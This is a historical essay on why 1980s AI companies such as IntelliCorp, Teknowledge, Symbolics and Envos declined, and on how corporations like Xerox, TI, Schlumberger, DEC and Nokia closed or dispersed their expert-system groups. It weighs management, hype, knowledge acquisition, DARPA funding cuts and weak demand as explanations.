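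The new product, ProKappa, was for Unix workstations. For Windows PCs, IntelliCorp bought a small company, MegaKnowledge, for over $3 million in 1990, because a demonstration of its program, Kappa, had impressed IntelliCorp's staff at a conference the year before. They rewrote 90 per cent of Kappa's code. IntelliCorp now presented the Kappa products mainly as tools for object-oriented programming, in which programmers build software from objects much like those in KEE.

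The change made technical sense but put customers in an awkward position. A bank planning a three-year project in early 1990, for example, could use KEE, which IntelliCorp was starting to neglect, or ProKappa, which was new and unproven and would require the bank to rewrite any systems it had already built in KEE. It could avoid both risks by waiting. Phillips reports that the change confused customers, who stopped buying, and that IntelliCorp's Lisp programmers disliked it too. Symbolics had made a similar mistake with the 3670 in 1984.

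IntelliCorp shipped 4,000 copies of Kappa PC in the first six months, nearly as many as all the mid-sized shells sold in the United States in 1989. But the company's total sales for the fiscal year that ended in June 1991 were only $14 million, which would be just $3,500 a copy even if all of it had come from those 4,000 copies. A company that had relied on $60,000 licences and expensive training needed far more customers at these prices.

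IntelliCorp lost $14.8 million that year. It laid off about 50 people, a quarter of its staff, and wrote down the value of Kappa. Friedland, who had left for NASA in 1987, later said that the company had grown slowly until about 1992, but these results show that the decline started earlier.

In August 1991, KnowledgeWare, which made tools for software engineers, agreed to buy IntelliCorp for $34.2 million in KnowledgeWare shares. This was about 2.4 times IntelliCorp's annual sales, a generous price for a company whose losses exceeded its sales. KnowledgeWare wanted IntelliCorp's skills in object-oriented programming, Unix and Windows, and IntelliCorp wanted to reach mainstream software developers. IntelliCorp was not yet desperate for cash, as it had $13 million in the bank and no long-term debt.

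Then KnowledgeWare reported an unexpected loss, several of its top executives left, and its share price fell sharply. The two companies called off the merger in November, which Intelligent Systems Report's *IntelliCorp, KnowledgeWare cancel merger* (1991) described as "a stunning move". At about the same time, Tech Monitor reported that IntelliCorp had lost $2.5 million in its latest quarter, on sales of $1.9 million. Thomas Kehler, IntelliCorp's chairman and chief executive, left, and Katharine Branscomb took over.

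### IntelliCorp's long decline

In fiscal 1992, IntelliCorp lost $9 million on revenue of $9 million. Branscomb left that year, and Kenneth Haas, the chief financial officer, replaced her. Haas found the company a new line of work with SAP, a fast-growing German company whose software manages accounting, manufacturing and other business operations. IntelliCorp sent three technical staff to Germany to learn SAP's software and teach object-oriented programming.

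IntelliCorp's revenue recovered to $17.5 million by 1995, but much of it came from a few large customers. When the telephone company GTE decided to abandon IntelliCorp's technology, revenue fell to $11 million and IntelliCorp cut a third of its staff. It then concentrated on SAP's customers, and by about 2000 it was using its software mainly to support consulting.

In fiscal 2001, IntelliCorp had revenue of $25.6 million, more than in its last profitable year, but still lost $7 million. By Dinger's figures, it had no profitable year from fiscal 1991 to 2001 and lost about $62 million over that period. The company survived until May 2019, when it sold its assets to Tricentis, a software-testing firm, although Friedland and Feigenbaum both remembered it going out of business around 2001 or 2002.

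### The two companies compared

| | Teknowledge | IntelliCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Price | M.1: $10,000 to $12,000; S.1: $50,000 to $80,000 | KEE: $30,000, or $60,000 with training and support |
| Services | Half of sales in late 1985; main focus from early 1988 | Overtook software sales over time; main focus by about 2000 |
| Language | Announced a move from Lisp and Prolog to C in 1985 | Sold KEE in Lisp; added C products around 1990 |
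| Worst period | 1987 to 1988 | 1991 to 1992 |
| Outcome | Agreed to merge in late 1988 | Sale to KnowledgeWare failed in November 1991 |

IntelliCorp outlasted Teknowledge as an independent company, even though it stayed with Lisp about five years longer. It also charged much more for KEE, its main product, than Teknowledge charged for M.1. KEE's customers were mostly large companies and government laboratories with difficult technical problems. A $99 PC program could not replace KEE for them, though M.1 was much easier to replace. KEE had few such customers, however, and IntelliCorp lost many of them when it tried to reach a larger market.

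The two companies also declined at different times, so it is hard to treat their failures as one crash. From July to September 1988, Teknowledge sold $1.7 million of software and services and was looking for a buyer. IntelliCorp was then recovering from its losses, and its best year was still ahead. Its sales were not similarly low until the same three months of 1991, when they were $1.9 million.

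## How large corporations closed or dispersed their AI groups

Large corporations had AI groups for three purposes. Some, such as Xerox and TI, had divisions that sold AI products to outside customers. Others, such as the oil-services company Schlumberger, ran central AI research laboratories. Many also had departments that built expert systems for their own staff, as DEC did with XCON.

A sales division had to earn a profit from customers, and its parent company could close or sell it if it didn't. A laboratory depended on the corporate research budget, and therefore on what senior managers thought of its work. An internal department needed another part of the company, such as a factory or a loan office, to keep paying for its systems.

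Defence contractors also had money from the Pentagon. Fritz Kunze, a founder of the Lisp company Franz, told the Computer History Museum that the Pentagon had pressed firms such as Lockheed to buy Lisp workstations. According to Edward Feigenbaum, DARPA also brought Boeing and Lockheed into its expert-systems research, and outside researchers had to pass on their knowledge to both companies. A change in the Pentagon's plans was probably a greater threat to such firms' AI groups than a weak commercial market.

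A corporate AI group could survive the failure of a vendor. The machines and expert-system shells it had already bought still worked, and its programmers could move a useful system to another computer.

### Xerox and Envos

In late August 1988, Xerox turned its AI sales division into a separate company, Envos, in Mountain View, California. Electronic News' *Xerox spins out AI operation* (1988) described this as a virtual exit from the AI market. According to Tech Monitor, Envos's 70 employees would own most of the company; The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* put their share at 85 per cent.

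Envos agreed to support Xerox's existing Lisp machines and keep selling one model. Its new business was software for Sun workstations, including Medley (Xerox's environment for writing Lisp programs) and a program for modelling a whole production line. It also had a two-year agreement to use programming technology from the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC).

Envos closed in the spring of 1989 after nine months, shortly after announcing a new version of NoteCards, a program for linking notes. Tech Monitor reported that Xerox took back responsibility for all the products but had not decided whether to keep or sell them. Of 22 professional employees, 13 lost their jobs, and the others went to work for Xerox as employees or consultants. The earlier figure of 70 may include clerical and other staff, or Envos may have shrunk before it closed.

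Roger McKee, the former chief executive of Envos, told The Scientist that the trouble began when Xerox did not accept the initial business plan. He still worked for Xerox, so he had little reason to invent a complaint against it. If he was right, Envos needed approval, and perhaps money, from Xerox, its former parent, even though Xerox was only a minority shareholder.

Envos also had to compete with Lucid on Sun workstations. Lucid was the dominant seller of Lisp by early 1990, according to the newsletter that Paul Harmon edited for Cutter Information Corp. At the same time, Envos was still supporting Xerox's old hardware.

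The closure ended Xerox's sales of Lisp systems, but PARC continued. A Xerox spokesman said the company was still "absolutely" committed to spinning off other technologies.

### Texas Instruments, Sperry and IBM

TI, which had once owned a quarter of LMI, left the business more gradually. Cutter Information Corp. reported that by early 1990 TI was keeping a "very low profile" and earning far more from AI consulting than from its shells. TI offered customers tailored versions of its own applications, such as a program for balancing work along a production line.

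Lisp machines from TI and Symbolics still made up about 20 per cent of the hardware used mainly for expert systems, but customers had bought most of them before 1989. Phillips dates the end of TI's Explorer to 1991.

TI had made some of its earlier sales at low prices. Peter Friedland, who went to NASA after leaving IntelliCorp, told the Computer History Museum that DARPA had negotiated a large purchase from TI. NASA joined the deal and paid less than $50,000 for each Explorer, under half the usual price. Such orders increased sales but probably left TI with much less profit on each machine.

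TI's employees kept building expert systems. Instructors at the company's internal training centre had taught them to use Personal Consultant Plus, a shell that TI sold, but by early 1990 the instructors were teaching ADS, a rival shell from Aion that also ran on mainframes. So TI's use of expert systems did not depend on the success of its own AI products.

The computer maker Sperry sold TI's Lisp machine under its own name. Feigenbaum, who was on Sperry's board, said the company gave up after about three years, which matches the length of the contract it had signed with TI in 1985. He blamed the sales staff, who could not or would not switch from selling ordinary computers. But Feigenbaum was one of the leading promoters of expert systems and may have judged the product too leniently. By 1988 Symbolics was also having trouble selling Lisp machines, even though its sales staff knew them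 well.

IBM put Herb Schorr in charge of its expansion into new businesses, including AI. "We were susceptible to the same hype as everyone else," he recalled. Schorr left after about two years, but IBM continued its AI work. In 1989, it was selling its own version of KEE and two other tools, and it announced that AD/Cycle, its new software development framework, would include a part for expert systems.

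Harmon estimated that IBM probably made little money from these tools that year. But it could profit when a customer bought a larger mainframe to run an expert system. Harmon wrote that IBM, DEC and Sun all saw expert systems as one of the more promising ways to sell hardware in the 1990s. Envos had no hardware profits to cover weak software sales.

### Schlumberger's laboratories

Schlumberger started a small AI research group in Ridgefield, Connecticut, in the late 1970s. In October 1980, its chip-making subsidiary, Fairchild, opened a larger AI laboratory in Palo Alto, California. According to Brachman's *Research at Fairchild*, the laboratory was supposed to introduce AI to Fairchild and widen Schlumberger's expertise. Its researchers could work on any branch of AI, whether or not they expected the work to lead to a product.

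The best-known result of Schlumberger's AI work was the Dipmeter Advisor, which used measurements of the tilt of rocks around a borehole to work out the geology further away. Doug Lenat, who worked on it, told the Computer History Museum that the company was worried because its best interpreter, Al Gilbreath, was about to retire. Even a fraction of his skill would have been worth keeping. Gilbreath knew the US Gulf Coast best, and his methods also suited the Niger Delta, which has similar geology, but they made no sense for the reefs of western Canada.

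Reid Smith, who managed several of Schlumberger's research centres, recalled that the company began using the program in its services to customers around 1983. For a time it charged an extra 50 cents a foot, or $2,000 for a 4,000-foot borehole. Smith did not know the total revenue. Without that figure, it would have been hard to show senior managers what the research was worth.

Much of the useful work was not AI in any narrow sense. The biggest improvement in the Dipmeter Advisor's performance came from better software for turning raw signals into features that the rules could use. Smith wrote the graphics and thought they had "a bigger impact than anything". Two other AI researchers, Elaine Kant and David Barstow, designed the software architecture for Schlumberger's field units. All customers relied on this architecture without seeing it.

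This may have helped the researchers keep their jobs, because a company that loses interest in AI still needs people who can build software for its field units. It also gave managers less reason to keep a separate AI laboratory.

Smith moved to Palo Alto in 1985 and later became director of the centre there. By then Schlumberger had moved the AI staff from Fairchild to other parts of the company. AI was a large part of the centre's work. Schlumberger made most of its money from oilfield services, and Smith said that he and Peter Hart, who had managed the AI staff at Fairchild, had both run centres "not regarded to be central to the business".

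In May 1990, three years after LMI's bankruptcy, Smith, then at the Schlumberger Laboratory for Computer Science in Austin, Texas, gave a conference talk on Schlumberger's AI work, *Artificial Intelligence in the Oilfield* (Smith, 1990). He later ran the company's laboratory in Cambridge, England, where most of the research was on rocks, fluids and drilling.

Schlumberger therefore seems to have dispersed its AI research rather than closing it in one step. Smith says the technology has "gone into the fabric" of the company. After a long career there, he is probably inclined to think so, but he cites Petrel as an example. Petrel is Schlumberger's software for describing oil reservoirs, and it uses rule-like methods alongside statistics and neural networks.

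### Systems for the company's own use

DEC used XCON to check customers' orders for computers, so the system had to change whenever the products did. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that maintaining it cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. That is about $770 a year for each of the roughly 3,500 rules it had in 1986.

DEC could justify this cost because it used the system on real orders, and a wrong configuration is expensive to fix. But it had to keep paying, because if it had dismissed the maintenance staff to save $2.7 million, the program would have started making mistakes with the next new product. In early 1990, Cutter Information Corp. still cited DEC as the model of a company that had integrated expert systems into its operations, so DEC had kept up its commitment well after the specialist vendors got into trouble.

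Some systems needed less upkeep because they dealt with subjects, such as geology and adhesives, that change more slowly than a computer maker's catalogue. Harmon thought that most collections of rules would be out of date within a year or two. Friedland objected that this was less true of programs that preserved a retiring specialist's knowledge, such as one that IntelliCorp built with 3M's leading expert on adhesives.

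The chemical company DuPont had many small expert systems instead of one large one. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) summarises a 1996 study of 130 of them by Guimaraes, Yoon and Clevenson. Most of the systems had a single developer. Success depended on the developer, the shell and the importance of the problem, among other things, but the researchers found no evidence that it depended on managers' support.

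That result makes sense for such small programs. An engineer who writes 80 rules to diagnose a faulty pump does not need a department, and head office has no large budget to cut. But if that engineer changes jobs, there may be no one left who knows how the rules work. The DuPont study covered what made systems successful, not how long they lasted.

Nokia's AI group has a better-documented history. It began in 1986 at Nokia Research Center in Finland and built systems for Nokia and for important customers, with very little basic research. Nokia later merged it into the centre's software technology department. Nurminen and colleagues, who had worked on the systems themselves, followed the eight most influential ones up to 2002:

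| System | Task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | A spin-off company took it over in 1989 and still developed it |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface was still in use |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | An independent company took it over in 1992 |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Trial use ended in 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Use ended around 1997 |
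| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | Use ended around 1992 |
| DXLib | Searching equipment manuals | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans for a bank | Possibly still in use |

NICAD outlasted the products it was built on. Its developers wrote the first version with KEE on a Symbolics machine, then moved it to C on Sun workstations and eventually to Windows.

The other systems ended for various reasons. DXCON was slow, with some operations taking half an hour, but Nokia used it for several hundred deliveries and stopped only when its fixed telephone exchange business declined. CabCon had more basic faults. It could not produce a wide enough range of cables, and it had no graphical interface, so users found it hard to correct its proposed designs. RFT's prototype was fairly easy to build, but keeping the design rules up to date became a problem.

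These were Nokia's best systems, as chosen by people who had helped to build them. Its less successful ones probably did worse.

### Gill's follow-up of early systems

In *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (MIS Quarterly, 1995), T. Grandon Gill looked at a much broader group of systems. Gill selected an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and traced them through a telephone survey.

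About a third of the expert systems in use in 1987 were still thriving in 1992. Companies had abandoned or stopped using most of them. If the rate of loss was constant, companies stopped using about one in five of the systems still in use each year.

Gill concluded that the systems had mostly met their technical and economic goals. The more important causes of disuse were managerial:

- users did not accept the system
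- the company could not keep its developers
- the move from development to maintenance went badly
- the organisation's priorities changed.

This is evidence against the idea that expert systems disappeared simply because they did not work. It also helps explain how an internal AI group could lose its systems even when no vendor had failed. The systems needed maintenance, and the people who could maintain them were often those who had built them.

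Managerial and technical causes are hard to separate, though. Suppose a bank has a loan-approval system with 800 rules, and the programmer who wrote them leaves. The bank then changes its lending policy, but nobody else dares to change the rules, so the program keeps giving advice based on the old policy and the loan officers stop using it. In a survey, the bank could truthfully say that it had lost a developer and that users had rejected the system. But the loss would have mattered less if the rules had been easier for another programmer to understand.

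Nokia's experience with RFT fits this explanation. Gill's findings are therefore good evidence about what happened inside companies, but they do not rule out faults in the technology. People asked about their own old projects may also be more willing to say that priorities changed than that the system was poor.

### Growing use and failing vendors

Harmon's review of the market in early 1990, published in the newsletter from Cutter Information Corp., was much more optimistic. He wrote that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident over the previous three years, even though several vendors had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988. He estimated that several hundred medium to large systems were in use, along with several thousand smaller ones for jobs such as running help desks and finding faults in equipment.

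These are rough totals at one moment, so they do not measure growth from year to year. Sales of shells show the trend better. In Harmon's table, US vendors' income from shells and similar tools rose 19 per cent, from $67.5 million in 1988 to $80.5 million in 1989. His text gives higher figures for mid-sized shells in both years, which would make the increase about 27 per cent. In either case, mainframe shells contributed $11 million of the growth.

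Harmon and Gill can both be right because Gill followed a fixed group of early systems, while Harmon estimated all systems in use, including new ones. Suppose companies have 300 working systems, and each year they stop using a fifth of their systems and add 150 new ones. After five years, about 98 of the original 300 are left, close to Gill's one-third, but the total has doubled to about 600.

The vendors' failures also don't rule out growing use of expert systems. A company could write many systems with one copy of a shell, so more systems did not always mean more sales. Companies that bought another shell often chose a different vendor. Aion's sales were rising quickly because its shell ran on both PCs and mainframes, while the makers of Lisp machines earned nothing from a customer who used an IBM mainframe.

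Published papers give some further evidence that companies kept using expert systems. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, and 97 per cent of the papers had come out since 1986. But papers often appear well after a project starts, and companies rarely publish one when they switch a system off.

Harmon declared the AI winter over in early 1990 and predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be even better for users and well-placed vendors, but the good years ended sooner than he expected. In 2018 he told the Computer History Museum that the markets for expensive shells, PC shells and mainframe shells had all faded at about the same time, and that companies' supposed need for several expert systems each had never appeared. Gill's survey ran to 1992, so it may have picked up part of a decline that began after Harmon wrote his review.

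Harmon also had an interest in the industry's success, since he sold a newsletter about it. But he reported bad news for many vendors and said his earlier figures had usually been a little too high. His account of 1989 is probably broadly right, even if his totals are wrong.

### From AI groups to computing departments

Research groups could buy a Lisp machine as an experiment, but they usually needed help from the management information systems (MIS) department, which ran the corporation's main computers, to put an expert system into daily use. Feigenbaum described "a giant wall" between the two groups. MIS managers were responsible for systems whose failure could cost a fortune in a day, and they worried about their jobs if anything went wrong.

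He ran into this at the oil company Shell, where IntelliCorp had sold KEE to the research group and wanted to reach the rest of the business. The MIS manager said it had already taken a lot of work to get the chief executive's permission for another piece of software, probably the language C, and that adding Lisp would be impossible.

Schorr once showed IBM's corporate management committee an expert system running live, and changed its rules in front of them. The committee liked it, but the data-processing centre's staff had been so afraid of a crash that they kept every other user off the computer for several hours beforehand. No company could clear its computer like that every day to run an expert system.

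Mainframe shells made the move easier because they ran on computers that the MIS department already controlled. In 1989, according to Cutter Information Corp., many companies bought one or a few mainframe copies of a shell and a large number of PC copies. Their programmers could learn on the PCs and test systems there before transferring them to the mainframe. Most MIS staff were still sceptical in early 1990, but Harmon thought they were beginning to change their minds.

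Once ordinary programmers could do this work, an AI group became harder to justify. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that customers, after their first experiments, tended to decide that the technology was too expensive or that they would do the work themselves. Managers at a large company had no reason to keep an AI group whose systems did not work, but they could also do without a successful one, because the computing department could take over its systems.

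NASA, though not a corporation, went through a similar change but kept using its system after moving it off Lisp machines. Friedland's group used TI Explorers for some of the work on a program that scheduled repairs to space shuttles between flights. The group then converted the program to run on the Kennedy Space Center's IBM computers, and it later moved to Apollo workstations. By Friedland's account, the program ended weekend overtime and saved at least $2 million on each shuttle overhaul.

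Large software companies could also build rules into their own products. Feigenbaum recalled that some employees of Oracle, the database company, attended a tutorial on expert systems in the mid-1980s and decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could put the technology into Oracle's software themselves. He thought they probably did, but offered no direct evidence.

Much of this work later went under the name "business rules". Staff took policies from a company's manuals and wrote them as rules for a program to enforce, which was easier than spending months interviewing a specialist. Nokia's MATIAS was an early example, since most of the knowledge it used about farm loans was already in the bank's documents. Harmon had heard that the American bank Wells Fargo once had 300 people working on business rules, whom a search for corporate AI departments would probably miss.

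## Which causes best explain the failures

Participants and later writers have blamed academic managers, uncontrolled research, technology that did not scale, inflated expectations and cuts in defence spending. These were all real problems, but some firms that lasted longer had them too. Comparing the firms suggests that they failed mainly because too few customers wanted Lisp machines or general expert-system tools at prices that covered the cost of making them useful. Firms did better if they moved to ordinary computers and had other income while they looked for a better product.

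### Firms that lasted longer

Inference began with the same handicap as many of its rivals, because its shell, ART, was written in Lisp for Symbolics machines. According to Phillips, the company had adapted ART to PCs, IBM mainframes and DEC's VAX computers by 1989. It made consulting a separate unit in 1988, and for about two years that unit brought in most of the revenue and all of the profit. In 1990 the unit's staff began experimenting with case-based reasoning, in which a program looks for past problems similar to a new one. This led to a product for customer-service call centres that was easy to set up and maintain. The part of the company that sold it went public in 1995.

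Four Carnegie Mellon scientists founded Carnegie Group in 1983. They sold shares to DEC, Ford, Boeing, Texas Instruments and the telephone company US West, and did custom work for these investors. By 1991 outside investors owned 55 per cent of the company. Custom applications made up 90 per cent of revenue in 1986 and still made up 70 per cent around 1990. This reliance on custom work made it hard to develop a general product. Carnegie Group had never made a profit by 1989, but by 1992 it had recorded eight profitable quarters.

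Neuron Data avoided Lisp machines from the start. It wrote its shell, Nexpert, in C and released it for the Apple Macintosh in 1986. Older expert-system firms laughed because few corporations used Macintoshes. But Neuron Data soon had versions for PCs and the main workstations, and it eventually had more than 10,000 licensees.

Phillips also describes four other firms that help to separate the causes:

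| Firm | Founders | Main product at first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | A consultant and an AI researcher | Shell for Lisp machines | Part went public in 1995 |
| Carnegie Group | Four university scientists | Lisp tools and custom systems | Sold for $35 million in 1998 |
| Neuron Data | A business graduate and two AI programmers | Shell for the Macintosh | Still in business in 1999 |
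| AICorp | A computer science professor | English-language database queries on mainframes | Went public in 1990, merged in 1992 |
| Palladian | An experienced software entrepreneur | Financial advice program for Lisp machines | Closed in 1989 |
| Gold Hill | An MIT graduate and two former classmates | Lisp for PCs | Laid off over half its remaining staff in 1990 |
| Lucid | Programmers from Symbolics, with others | Lisp for workstations | Sold off in pieces |

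The firms do not divide cleanly into successes and failures. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were also still in business in 1999, and IntelliCorp lasted two decades longer than Carnegie Group. The first three firms in the table did, however, avoid a collapse as large as Teknowledge's in the late 1980s.

### Academic managers

Phillips puts inexperienced management and academic bias first among the causes. University researchers won contracts by demonstrating new technology, while a company had to make a reliable product that solved a customer's problem. At the Computer History Museum's 2018 reunion, Edward Feigenbaum similarly said that AI was so little known in the early 1980s that the firms could attract only "second-tier and third-tier business people" to run them. He remembered IntelliCorp having three or four chief executives in a few years, which Denny Brown corrected to five.

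Having academic founders doesn't explain which firms failed and which lasted. Professors started Carnegie Group and AICorp, whereas Palladian's founder, Phil Cooper, had already built and sold a software firm. Palladian raised more than $20 million from leading investors, but its annual revenue probably never passed $3 million. Gold Hill's chief executive had worked in venture capital and management consulting. LMI and Symbolics both hired experienced executives before they went bankrupt, although by then they were already in trouble.

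Good management still mattered. Carnegie Group's first chief executive was a professional manager who resigned in 1987. Later that year Dennis Yablonsky arrived from another software company, focused more on sales and marketing, and eventually made the firm profitable. Both men came from business, so the difference seems to have been Yablonsky's ability or better timing.

At the reunion, Brad Allen of Inference argued that talented managers go where they can see demand. If so, the weak executives Feigenbaum remembered were partly a result of the weak market rather than its cause. Allen also pointed out that people with similar academic backgrounds had done very well in networking and databases.

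### Research in charge

Graylin and colleagues blame Symbolics's research department, which they say set the agenda for the whole company. They use the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's term "heterogeneous engineering" for the idea that people promoting a technology have to win over funders, customers and staff as well as make the technology work. On their account, Symbolics did only the technical work well.

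Symbolics' confusion about its purpose supports the students' account. In its 1985 annual report, the company said its goal was to lead the market in computers for AI. Noftsker told the students that Symbolics had always been a workstation company and never an AI company. Moon thought the main goal was to help people develop complex software quickly, but admitted that having fun with far-out ideas was also very influential. Weinreb, who disputes other parts of the study, agrees that this range of views was one of the company's biggest problems.

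The theory does not explain the wider collapse, though. LMI did little new work on its processor's architecture, yet it went bankrupt almost six years before Symbolics. At Symbolics, the research department had been just as powerful during the years of rapid growth. The students noticed this problem and attributed the timing of the decline to a full market, the end of missile-defence money and competition from Sun, none of which has much to do with who controlled research.

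The theory is also very broad. Weinreb found it hard to see what "heterogeneous engineering" meant beyond running a company well, and almost any business failure could be described as a failure to do that. The study is more useful for its narrower point that a powerful research department helps to explain why Symbolics had such high costs when its sales fell.

### Knowledge that was hard to collect

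The technology itself may have failed to scale because expert knowledge was too hard to acquire. Feigenbaum recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in Japan, an AI enthusiast, what message he should take home about expert systems. The answer was, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Reid Smith of Schlumberger suggested that the commercial tools gave little help with acquiring knowledge, which was the hardest part of the job. Feigenbaum agreed, saying, "We were selling reasoning, not answers."

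Doug Lenat proposed the most ambitious remedy: Cyc, a project he began in 1984 to write down enough common-sense facts for programs to fall back on when their specialist rules didn't apply. It was first expected to take ten years. According to Phillips, the 1989 estimate was five more years, and by 1999 a consumer product was still about ten years away. Cyc was a much larger project than a loan-approval program, but its delays fit the complaint that collecting knowledge was the bottleneck.

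With enough skilled people, though, some systems worked very well. Brown described one that Teknowledge built for General Motors' finance arm to spot car dealers whose accounts showed signs of fraud or mismanagement. Only two specialists knew how to do this, and they could not keep up. Shortly before the program reached its test version, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the company $8 million. When Teknowledge ran the program on that dealer's old accounts, it detected the trouble about a year before the bankruptcy. But Brown said building such systems took Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI.

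Firms that lasted had the same problem. Inference needed a lot of consulting to finish American Express's system. Lenat, who advised Inference, said customers generally switched off ART's more advanced features because they did not understand them. A former Neuron Data employee told Phillips that customers built clever applications with Nexpert but never put them into use. That is probably an exaggeration, since Nexpert had thousands of users, but it suggests that Neuron Data had not solved the problem either.

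The firms differed in how they earned money despite it. Carnegie Group had investors who paid for custom work, and Inference charged for consulting and then found an application that needed less specialist knowledge. Neuron Data sold tools for other companies to build into their own software. Teknowledge also had a strong custom-applications group, but put software first.

### Inflated expectations

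Phillips writes that the press in some respects created the AI industry and then destroyed it. Tom Knight, a co-founder of Symbolics, put most of the blame on Feigenbaum. According to Graylin and colleagues, Knight complained that Feigenbaum had encouraged people to expect computers to replace doctors within ten years.

But bad publicity did not reliably stop sales. In January 1985 one magazine warned against a repeat of the intelligent-machine hype of the 1950s, and the next month a San Francisco newspaper reported that AI was out of favour with venture capitalists. Symbolics then had its best year. In June 1990, after several years of layoffs and bankruptcies, AICorp still raised $21.4 million in a public offering that valued it at $80 million. Its expert-system shell worked closely with IBM's mainframe software, which seems to have mattered more to investors than the mood around AI.

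Expectations probably did more damage by making early demand look permanent. A 1986 study for the accountants Coopers & Lybrand found most financial-services executives "less than enthusiastic" about expert systems, though a significant share felt they could not risk staying out. Some companies bought Symbolics machines without knowing what to do with them. A bank in that position might buy two machines to find out whether AI mattered and then buy no more.

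To vendors, those first purchases looked like the start of a growing market. Allen said that Inference's monthly revenue reached a million dollars the month after it first shipped its product, but called this "an illusion because it was all early adopters". A company that hired staff or signed a ten-year lease because of this revenue was in trouble when the experiments ended.

### The loss of defence customers

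The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) concluded that the growth of AI research had depended largely on public investment, with most of the federal share coming from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a programme to advance chips, computer architecture and AI software together. A trade-press story reposted by Newman (1984) reported plans to raise its budget from $50 million to $95 million in fiscal 1985. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* puts the total at over $1 billion by 1993.

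Phillips writes that the programme gave aerospace firms $700 million to become expert in AI. That figure seems too high, since it would have left less than a third of the money for universities, chips and new kinds of computer. But even a much smaller sum would have paid for many Lisp machines and shells.

DARPA did cut its spending on AI, but rather late. According to kube-dojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an unsigned online history, it spent this much on expert systems:

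| Period | DARPA's spending on expert systems |
|---|---:|
| 1986 | $3.6 million |
| 1988 | $5.2 million |
| 1989–1990 | $3.0 million |

The cut after 1988 was about 42 per cent. The wider budget for AI and robotics began falling in 1987 and was below $31 million by 1989–1990. By 1993 Strategic Computing was no longer a separate item in DARPA's budget.

DARPA's cuts came too late to start the collapse. Symbolics was losing money by the summer of 1986, LMI was bankrupt by April 1987, and Teknowledge's sales collapsed while DARPA's spending on expert systems was still rising. The later cut in expert-system money was only $2.2 million, while Symbolics's annual product revenue had already fallen by $46 million. DARPA also paid for Lisp machines through other research grants and contractors, so the full effect of its cuts was surely larger than $2.2 million. Even so, the cuts seem more likely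 to have made recovery harder than to have caused the collapse.

DARPA did not abandon AI either. Brian McCune of Advanced Decision Systems recalled a 1989 discussion, at the end of what was apparently Strategic Computing's first phase, about whether to end AI funding altogether. Supporters pointed to one logistics program that they said had saved the Defense Department enough to pay for 25 years of AI research, and the funding continued. Feigenbaum rejected the suggestion that funding fell away once Japan's Fifth Generation Project no longer looked like a threat. He thought DARPA had used Japan to argue for money it wanted anyway.

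Noftsker blamed a different defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. He told Graylin and the other students that researchers funded through the programme had bought many of Symbolics's machines. The students made this a large part of their explanation, and wrote that the fall in sales partly coincided with the programme's end. Weinreb doubts this explanation. He says that many buyers had more general DARPA funding, and that the students' argument works if readers substitute DARPA for missile defence.

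Weinreb's version fits the dates better. The missile-defence programme continued until 1993, long after Symbolics's sales began to fall. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative began in the same year as the missile-defence programme and had a very similar name, so Noftsker or the students may have confused the two. Some missile-defence researchers may well have bought Lisp machines, but neither side gives a count.

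Other firms' experience also weakens the defence explanation. Carnegie Group lost its defence business, 40 per cent of its revenue, in 1992 and laid off a fifth of its staff, but it was growing again by 1994. Inference found DARPA contracts hard to get because it had few links to the leading university laboratories. Phillips thinks this difficulty helped Inference survive, because the company had to find commercial customers such as American Express. That account relies on an interview with Chuck Williams, a founder of Inference, who had reason to present early rejection as an advantage.

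Government customers could be a risk even when they liked a product. NASA was Inference's first customer and wanted to use ART in its mission control centre, but needed a version that ran on PCs. So NASA wrote its own imitation, CLIPS, and licensed it cheaply to industry, in competition with Inference.

### Was there a market?

Participants at the Computer History Museum disagreed most sharply about demand. Paul Harmon said there had never been enough of a market for large expert systems. When Burt Grad, the moderator, asked whether the others agreed, Lenat said, "No, of course not," and Friedland disagreed too.

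Lenat thought the tools were too difficult and vendors had not taught customers enough. He would have used expert systems to build better tools for making expert systems before selling them widely. Friedland believed that a market existed but that nobody had correctly judged which parts to enter, when, and how much to spend. Herb Schorr, formerly of IBM, suggested that the technology was premature and the companies probably had too little capital.

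Harmon and Lenat may have been describing the same shortage of customers. Suppose an expert system would save a factory $100,000, but the shell costs $50,000 and the consultants another $150,000. The factory won't buy it, which Harmon would attribute to a lack of demand and Lenat to a tool that is too hard to use. If better software cut the consulting bill to $20,000, the factory would buy it, but nobody at the meeting could show that such software had been possible in the 1980s.

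Lucid's history supports Harmon on the narrower market for Lisp. Lucid's customers did not need a Lisp machine, and computer makers such as Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard sold its software. Phillips reports that Lucid's difficulties were never technical. Yet Lucid's revenue peaked at $5 million a year. If expensive hardware had been Lisp's only obstacle, Lucid should have done far better. Gold Hill, which put Lisp on PCs, shrank from 85 employees to 21 before its 1990 layoffs.

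Moving to ordinary computers seems to have been necessary for lasting success, but it was not enough. Inference, Carnegie Group, Neuron Data and Teknowledge all made the move, and Teknowledge still collapsed.

Thomas Haigh, a historian at the meeting, compared expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. The database industry also had academic founders, venture capital and bad managers, but the opportunity was so large that somebody was bound to become a billionaire. Brown thought databases benefited from having a standard language, SQL, while every expert-system vendor had its own. McCune replied that standards usually follow success. Databases replaced systems that every company already had, and expert-system tools were far from doing that.

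Friedland warned against expecting too much of any young industry. He said that only one of four leading biotechnology firms from the same period had survived. Grad objected that individual database and desktop publishing companies had also disappeared, but their industries had become enormous. Both points seem right. Several failed start-ups are normal in a young industry, but the absence of even one very large winner needs explaining.

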